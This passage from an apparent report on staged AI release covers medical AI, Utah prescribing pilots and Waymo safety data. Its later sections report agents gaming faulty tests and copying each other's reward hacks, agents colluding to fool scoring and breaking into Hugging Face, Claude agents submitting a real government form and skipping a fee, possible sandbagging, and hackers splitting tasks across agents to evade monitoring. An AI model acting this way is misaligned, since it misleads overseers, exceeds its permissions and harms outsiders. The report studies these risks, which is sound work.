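The study also lost 63% of its participants. If one in 100 of the original users had a serious crisis during the year, that would be about 12 people. All of them could be among the 743 who did not return, in which case the results would show nothing unusual.

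### Doctors working without AI

Repeated use of AI may also weaken skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who had become used to this help found fewer adenomas without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres that counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the lower rate reflects a loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas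 they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients, and the harm fell on people who had not used AI themselves.

After the centres introduced AI, they randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist. This made it unlikely that doctors were choosing AI for the patients with the most adenomas. But it did not make the period after AI was introduced comparable with the period before. The review notes that the patients may have changed, or that detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. A group of doctors who worked through the same six months without AI would have helped rule out these explanations.

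The number of doctors also matters because the harm is a loss of skill in individual doctors. A set of 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors is less informative than the same number by several hundred. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

Mori also helped run a Norwegian trial that did not find this effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

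| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they rely on AI and recover it afterwards. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. The Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors. The Polish study put the odds of finding an adenoma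 31% lower after AI, while the Norwegian range for experienced doctors goes down only to 24% lower odds. But the Norwegian trial counted a different kind of finding, had even fewer doctors, and could have missed a smaller loss.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

The model's behaviour can also change with prolonged use. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted him. That month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines work best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

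If a model's safeguards weaken over long conversations, a safety test made up of short exchanges would overstate how well the model protects someone who talks to it for hours. The people who most need the safeguards may also be the most exposed to this weakening, if distress is what keeps them talking.

The trials of chatbot users were poorly suited to finding this problem. Kirk and colleagues limited daily conversations to about ten minutes and used a steering vector to keep the chatbot's manner constant. Ibrahim and colleagues ended each conversation after at most 20 turns and cleared the chatbot's memory before the next. These choices made the dose easier to control, but they removed the conditions in which safeguards weaken, such as long conversations.

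Long simulated conversations can reveal this fault without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually.

### What an average can hide

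A trial that compares average scores can miss severe harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in 100 by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, one of the largest and most precise of its kind, had a margin of 0.05 in either direction, so it could not have distinguished that drop from no effect.

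Counting individual crises would not have helped much. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. By the rule of three, finding no cases among the 1,996 people who had at least one session would be compatible with harm to as many as about one person in 670. This limit also assumes that people in trouble would recognise it and press the button. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, one or two participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week anyway.

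The randomised trials also ended within about a month, apart from follow-up surveys, so they cannot show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for years. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference when the trial ended, but two weeks later participants felt more competent and independent, so even a short follow-up can change the result.

Trials can leave out the people most at risk. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Kirk and colleagues report excluding people only for failing attention and engagement checks. But a sample of the general population contains few people with a history of psychosis, so those people's results would barely affect the average. Excluding them for their own safety, as the rofecoxib trial did with recent heart attack patients, would leave their risk unmeasured.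 Kirk and colleagues also recruited only adults, while a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

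## Supervised introduction of medical AI and driverless cars

Researchers who study medical AI and driverless cars can count events such as wrong diagnoses and crashes, whereas trials of chatbot users rely mostly on questionnaires about feelings. They can then compare those counts with the counts for doctors or drivers who work without AI. Developers in both fields also start with small trials, usually with a professional who can overrule the machine. These early trials have revealed faults that testing missed, although many were too small or too short to rule out rare or delayed harms.

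### Shadow mode and small clinical trials

A clinic can test an AI system in shadow mode, where the system receives real patients' data and produces advice that nobody treating them sees, so it doesn't affect their care. Researchers later compare the advice with what the doctors did. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, recommends these silent trials, along with small pilots and staged rollouts, shortly before a health product's wide release.

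Shadow mode shows how often a system is wrong about the patients a clinic actually treats, but not how doctors respond to its advice. They may ignore good warnings, follow bad ones, or take so long reading them that other patients wait. Researchers check for these problems in a small supervised trial in which doctors see the advice but still make every decision.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about these early trials. The list includes errors and harm to patients, how easily staff could use the system, how their use changed with experience, and when and why the developers altered the system during the trial. The guideline covers only reporting and sets no minimum trial size, so a trial can satisfy every item and still be too small to reveal a rare harm.

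### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports one of the largest trials of a language model in live medical care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

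In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful response, although one case had too few notes to judge. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of responses could still have been harmful. Clinicians used the tool in about 60% of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, so a 3% rate would mean harmful responses in roughly 7,200 visits a year.

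The second version, based on GPT-4o, reads the notes in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. On 30 January 2025, Penda gave it to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. For the others it ran in shadow mode, so Penda knew which warnings they would have received.

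Penda treated the first month as an induction period, in which clinicians learned to use the tool and engineers fixed it. Staff watching clinicians work found that responses often arrived too late to be useful. Many people were now using the tool at once, which had not happened in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also removed warnings that asked for tests its clinics didn't offer.

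The shadow group also helped show that clinicians who could see the warnings were at first doing little better than those who couldn't. In both groups, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

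By 18 April, the study had covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
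| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. If Penda had judged the tool after four weeks, it would have seen little of this benefit.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Its involvement is unlikely to explain the result, because assignment was random and the raters did not know which group each record came from. But two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

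### Fewer errors, but no clear gain in health

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Penda would have needed about 24,400 responses per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and it had fewer than 8,000. More than 60% of patients did not respond, and those who had become seriously ill may have been among the least likely to answer.

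How patients behave after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere less often (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged AI Consult by patient satisfaction might therefore have rejected it for preventing unnecessary antibiotics, much as a flattering version of GPT-4o scored better in OpenAI's ratings.

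Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the shadow group. Each group had one death. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the induction month. AI Consult produced several red warnings, but the clinician may never have seen them because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably. In the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool recorded red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs. The clinician did not see these warnings because shadow mode protects patients from bad advice by hiding all of the tool's advice, including good advice.

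Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. With 20,589 visits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one harmful case in 6,900 visits, or 58 a year at Penda. This assumes that staff recognised and reported every case, which is doubtful for harms that take a long time to appear. For example, if the tool wrongly reassured a clinician about an early cancer, neither the phone call after eight days nor the safety reports would be likely to reveal it.

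Clinicians also took longer when they used the tool, which error rates don't measure. They spent a median of 16.4 minutes per patient with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

Clinicians may have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45 to 50% in the shadow group. This is somewhat reassuring after the Polish colonoscopy study, which raised the possibility that AI weakens doctors' skills. However, Penda did not take the tool away to test whether the improvement would last without it.

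### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI products that would otherwise break state rules, including rules on who may practise medicine. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the relevant regulator waive particular rules for one company and one product for up to a year, with at most two extensions. They can end the arrangement at any time.

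The first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic software that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

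Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But physicians were still checking every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

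Under the original agreement, Doctronic could apply for lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total. Utah now requires 250 in each group of medicines. This matters because even a large total can include little evidence about each drug. If no harm occurs in 250 renewals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of harm. If those 250 were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, each group would have only 25 renewals and an upper limit of 11%.

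In October 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in which software writes new prescriptions for eight creams and gels for mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients photograph their faces and answer health questions, and the app chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages.

| Patients | How physicians check the prescriptions | Highest rate of harm compatible with no cases by the end of the stage |
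|---|---|---|
| First 100 | They approve each one before it goes to a pharmacy | About 3% |
| Next 400 | They review all of them weekly, after the app has sent them | About 0.6% |
| Everyone after that | They review a sample of at least 10% each month | Depends on the number of patients |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. Nolla can advance only if its software matches the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and catches every "hard stop", a patient it should refer to a physician, such as someone who is pregnant.

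In the first stage, physicians can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so if none of the first 100 patients comes to harm, that is evidence about the software and the physicians working together. The number of prescriptions that physicians reject is better evidence about the software. Five rejections in 100 would just meet the 95% standard, but the true rejection rate could still be as high as 11%.

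There is even less evidence on hard stops, because only patients who should trigger one provide any. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients should have been referred, and the software referred all ten. It could still miss about one in four such patients in future. Pre-release tests can help here, since a developer can invent as many test cases involving pregnant patients as it needs. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

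In the last stage, most mistakes will go unreviewed. If the software wrote one bad prescription a month and physicians checked a random 10% of prescriptions, they would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the year's twelve mistakes.

Utah's rules for a serious incident are stricter than its rules for advancing to the next stage. A company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A single case is enough, as in the European rules that followed the death in Rennes.

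Follow-up is probably long enough to catch the most likely side effects, redness, dryness and peeling, because these usually appear within days or weeks and patients check in with the app weekly. But each stage ends after a set number of patients rather than a set time. If 100 people signed up in the first week, the first stage could end before most of them had used a cream for long. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so physicians would also not know yet whether the software had chosen well.

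Some harms could take longer to appear and could affect people other than the patient. One of the permitted drugs, clindamycin, is an antibiotic, and bacteria can become resistant to it over months of use. A physician reviewing prescriptions one at a time might approve every one without noticing the resistance. Utah has limited the possible damage by starting with low-risk creams. The refill pilots include drugs that people take for years, so short follow-up is a bigger problem there. If the software renews a prescription when a blood test is overdue, the patient may seem well for months.

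### From safety drivers to paying passengers

Developers of driverless cars begin with a trained safety driver behind the wheel, who takes over when the car makes a mistake. They then remove the driver and carry employees, then invited riders, and finally the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went through these steps in Phoenix. It invited local residents to ride in 2017, at first with safety drivers. Its published record of driverless trips starts in 2019, and it opened the service to the public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

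Safety drivers, like the physicians in Utah, prevent some of the harm that the developer wants to measure. A low crash rate at this stage may be due to alert drivers, so developers also study each takeover and simulate what the car would have done without it. The next stages limit who rides in the car, but pedestrians, cyclists and others on the road are exposed from the first trip.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

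| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The result for injuries is too large to be due to chance, but it depends on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo raises that estimate because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts the correction at 32%. Without it, Waymo would still have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes.

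Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging the driving software, but less for judging whether streets have become safer for pedestrians.

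The totals also combine cities with different results. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where Waymo did not open to the public until 2025. In Atlanta, Waymo's newest city in the comparison, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries by March 2026, while typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Average human drivers would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. The Atlanta result alone is therefore almost no evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes there, although the results from other cities make this more believable.

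### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Crashes on American roads kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. It would need about 395 million miles if one person died, and about 525 million if two did.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one, because the human figures include similar cases.

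To show that driverless cars are safer than people, a company needs many more miles. If the cars halved the death rate, the company would need about 2.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Waymo drives just over 4 million miles a week, so at its present size it would need about nine more years. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. If there are fewer deaths per mile on city streets, Waymo would need even more miles.

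Waymo can reasonably use serious injuries as a substitute for deaths, because they are more common and many result from the same kinds of crash. Its cars had 3 serious-injury crashes, against an expected 58. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The substitute would fail if the cars prevented most ordinary crashes but occasionally caused an unusually deadly one.

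### School buses and roadworks

Crash statistics can miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop when a school bus picks up or drops off children. In autumn 2025, after Waymo had expanded to Austin and Atlanta, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases, many of them with cameras on the buses, and federal regulators opened an investigation. In December, Waymo issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars, which involved updating their software, not taking them off the road. The school district reported further violations after Waymo had begun fixing the problem.

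Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles by then, but the right measure of exposure for this fault was how often its cars met a stopped school bus, which happens mainly at certain hours on school days. A regulator who looked only at injuries would have seen an excellent record, but the buses' cameras recorded each violation, so no injury was needed to reveal the fault.

Another problem appeared when Waymo moved onto motorways. In May 2026, it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crashes related to motorway construction in Phoenix, so the company acted before one occurred in that city, at least. Waymo's 271-million-mile comparison excludes motorways, so it offers little guidance on how safe the cars are on them.

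Since 2021, federal regulators have required Waymo and its competitors to report crashes, including very minor ones. Infobae reports that David Harkey, president of the IIHS, nonetheless warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary statistics can serve as publicity and distract from minor incidents and unusual failures. The school bus violations support Koopman's point, though they don't cast doubt on the large drop in injuries.

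### Why chatbots are harder to supervise

A car crash does its damage at once, so delayed harm is rarely a problem, and a developer can make up for a short stage with a larger fleet. Adding users to a short stage would not reveal that a chatbot makes people dependent over several months.

Medical AI and driverless cars also do a limited range of tasks. Acne software can choose the wrong cream, for example, and physicians can recognize that mistake. General chatbots do a much wider range of tasks, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that methods designed to evaluate one task do not work well for thousands. Exposure to chatbots is also harder to measure, because each user decides how much to use them.

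Chatbot developers can also halt a release quickly, but OpenAI itself chose the measures for its GPT-4o update and decided what result would count as bad. Nolla agreed on its conditions with regulators before treating anyone, and a single severe event brings back full supervision.

Developers could make part of a chatbot's use more like these narrower products. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing important uses, such as checking symptoms, and defining what could go wrong in each. For symptom checking, a serious failure would be missing signs that someone needs urgent care. A developer could then release a new model to a small group and count such failures. To find out whether anyone was hurt, the developer would also need to know what happened after the conversation. Penda could phone its patients and look up their later visits, but a chatbot developer usually has no access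 to a user's medical records.

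## Harms that a small early group cannot show

A developer can enlarge its first cohort to look for rare harms, and watch it for longer to look for delayed or cumulative ones. Even then, a small early group can miss harms that arise only when many users or agents affect one another, harms caused by people the developer would never invite, and harms that begin after the product or the model's behaviour has changed. Keeping the group small also does not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

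### When users or agents affect one another

Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a residential street that saves them two minutes. With a hundred users in the city, nobody on the street notices, but with a hundred thousand, cars jam the street every morning and the shortcut saves no time. The app gives the same advice in both cases, so watching the first hundred drivers for a year would not reveal the problem.

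AI agents can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. To get their own jobs through, they sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so when one makes a mistake, many others often make it too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

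Agents can also copy each other. The arithmetic for rare harms assumed that cases occur independently, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests. Honest agents submitted correct code anyway or reported the problem. Others cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

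Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the code had passed an automatic check. In another experiment, agents worked in networks of 256, and each saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, nothing yet in the record | 33% |
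| In a team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The 33% cheating rate in the first round came mostly from a sentence in the team instructions, rather than from being in a team. The sentence said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. But the jump to 94% came from seeing a teammate's cheat.

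In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents grew from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Team size alone had little effect on cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 when the record was empty. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread was not inevitable.

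Good results from testing AI agents separately are much less reassuring if the agents can copy each other in use. If a developer tests 3,000 agents one at a time and none cheats, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for the rate of cheating. At most about ten of 10,000 agents in use should then cheat on their own. But if those 10,000 share a record and copy the first cheats that are accepted, thousands could cheat. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a pilot with a team of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including an agent that starts the cheating.

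Catching the first case may not be enough to prevent more. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

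Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so a developer can test whether a model copies cheats with one agent and a made-up record instead of thousands of agents. Vaid recommends showing agents the graded work of others in safety tests. The result will depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It may also depend on the task, because Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small models to stronger ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

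Developers can simulate larger groups to learn how far a behaviour spreads, but the size they need is hard to guess. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points for matching. Above a certain group size, every simulation that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a Llama model preferred one word when asked alone, but groups of six or more agents tended to settle on the other.

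Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because they first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible short history of play, then simulated the agents from those records. This method would not work for agents that write software or answer email, because they have too many possible histories to list. For simple opinions, there is some evidence that tests with moderately sized groups are informative. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly with size. A test with 50 agents would therefore get the pull in larger groups roughly right or slightly underestimate it.

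Simulations help less when the harm spreads between people. If chatbots replace conversations with friends, each heavy user's friends have fewer conversations too. In a scattered cohort of a thousand, those friends can still talk to people outside the trial. A developer could measure the wider effect by releasing the product to whole schools or towns and comparing them with others that don't have it, but then the early group would no longer be small.

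### Early users who don't want to cause harm

If none of the selected organisations that first received Claude Mythos Preview misused it, that is almost no evidence of what a criminal would do with it. Expanding such a group from 50 partners to 200 would not help, because the same screening would still keep criminals out. By contrast, a large enough group of ordinary patients will include someone who has a rare reaction to a drug.

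Determined abusers also use a model in ways that ordinary customers have no reason to try. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by dividing their work into tasks that each looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic (2026) describes further cases of deliberate abuse between December 2025 and August 2026, involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Unlike Mythos Preview, these model lines are available to the public.

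Developers can hire people to attack the model, as in red teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the testers may have had only a few days and known only some of the methods that criminals will find over the following year. Their attacks also show how hard the model is to misuse, but not how many people will try to misuse it.

Testers should be allowed to split a task across several agents or accounts, as the hackers did. Anderson cites research in which monitoring each agent's work separately failed to detect tasks divided this way. Testing with a small random sample of the public would show more about misuse than testing with a larger group of partners, but it might also give a dangerous model to the people the restriction was meant to exclude.

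### A product that changes after the stage

A chatbot, unlike a drug's formula, often changes soon after people have tried it. OpenAI made a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a 16-week stage begun on one version would have ended on another. Even without changing the model, a developer can give it a memory, connect it to people's email or sell it to a new kind of customer.

Small changes can greatly affect how agents behave. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after reading one sentence about how the system accepted code. Newer versions of a model can also behave very differently in groups. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the agents reached no settlement. With Mythos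 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The newer model did better in this test, but a developer can't assume that newer models always will.

Users may not notice when a product changes. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately weakened some answers without telling the people who received them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a company made a similar change after an early stage, the first users could not easily report that the product had changed since they tried it.

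Repeating the stage after each update would solve this problem for harms that appear quickly. For a harm that takes six months to appear, the developer would have to freeze the product for six months or accept results about a version it has already replaced. It could instead follow one group of users through all the updates and compare them with people who don't use the product. That would show whether the product, updates included, harms people over time. But it would be much harder to tell which update was responsible, and the result would still be about past versions.

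### A model that behaves differently once many people use it

A model might also behave well during a limited release and worse later, even if nobody changes it. There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests and act differently in them. But a limited release is real use, so recognising tests would not by itself make a model behave better for the first thousand users than for the next million. The model would have to respond to something that differs between the two stages.

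That could happen without the model planning it. Anderson describes a scenario in which many copies of a model encounter the same trigger, such as a popular website or a message from another agent, and all begin to misbehave. A small first group might never encounter the trigger. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this scenario, because many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. But Anderson also cites a study of ideas that spread between agents, which found the risk easy to reduce at present.

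A more troubling hypothesis is that a model could behave well on purpose until it has wide access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers a related possibility in its 2026 risk report, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Anthropic presents this as something a model could do, and a model recognizing that it is being tested is not, on its own, evidence of such a plan.

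Anthropic's investigation of four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests provides some evidence against the idea that models plan to wait before causing harm. In each incident, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during what was supposed to be a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. However, the investigation covered only four incidents, and a model that hid its aims well would leave little evidence of them. Claude Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This shows that its answers depended on who it was told would see them, but not that it was planning to wait.

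Researchers can test for such sensitivity by rerunning a model from the same point in its work with different clues about its situation. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A developer could also vary clues about how many people use the model or how closely anyone is watching. This works only if the developer guesses which clues matter and can make them convincing, so the developer would also need to keep checking behaviour just as carefully after widening access.

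### Harm to people outside the group

The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were not supposed to involve outsiders. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days and concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

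The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together, they made progress that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

Of the 533 agents active on their message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. This is similar to the 94% of Vaid's agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. But it probably overstates how readily an ordinary agent would join because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential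 details from their report, though the investigators say they marked any important removals.

Anthropic's tests have also affected outsiders. On 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and another that obtained public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that most involved "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

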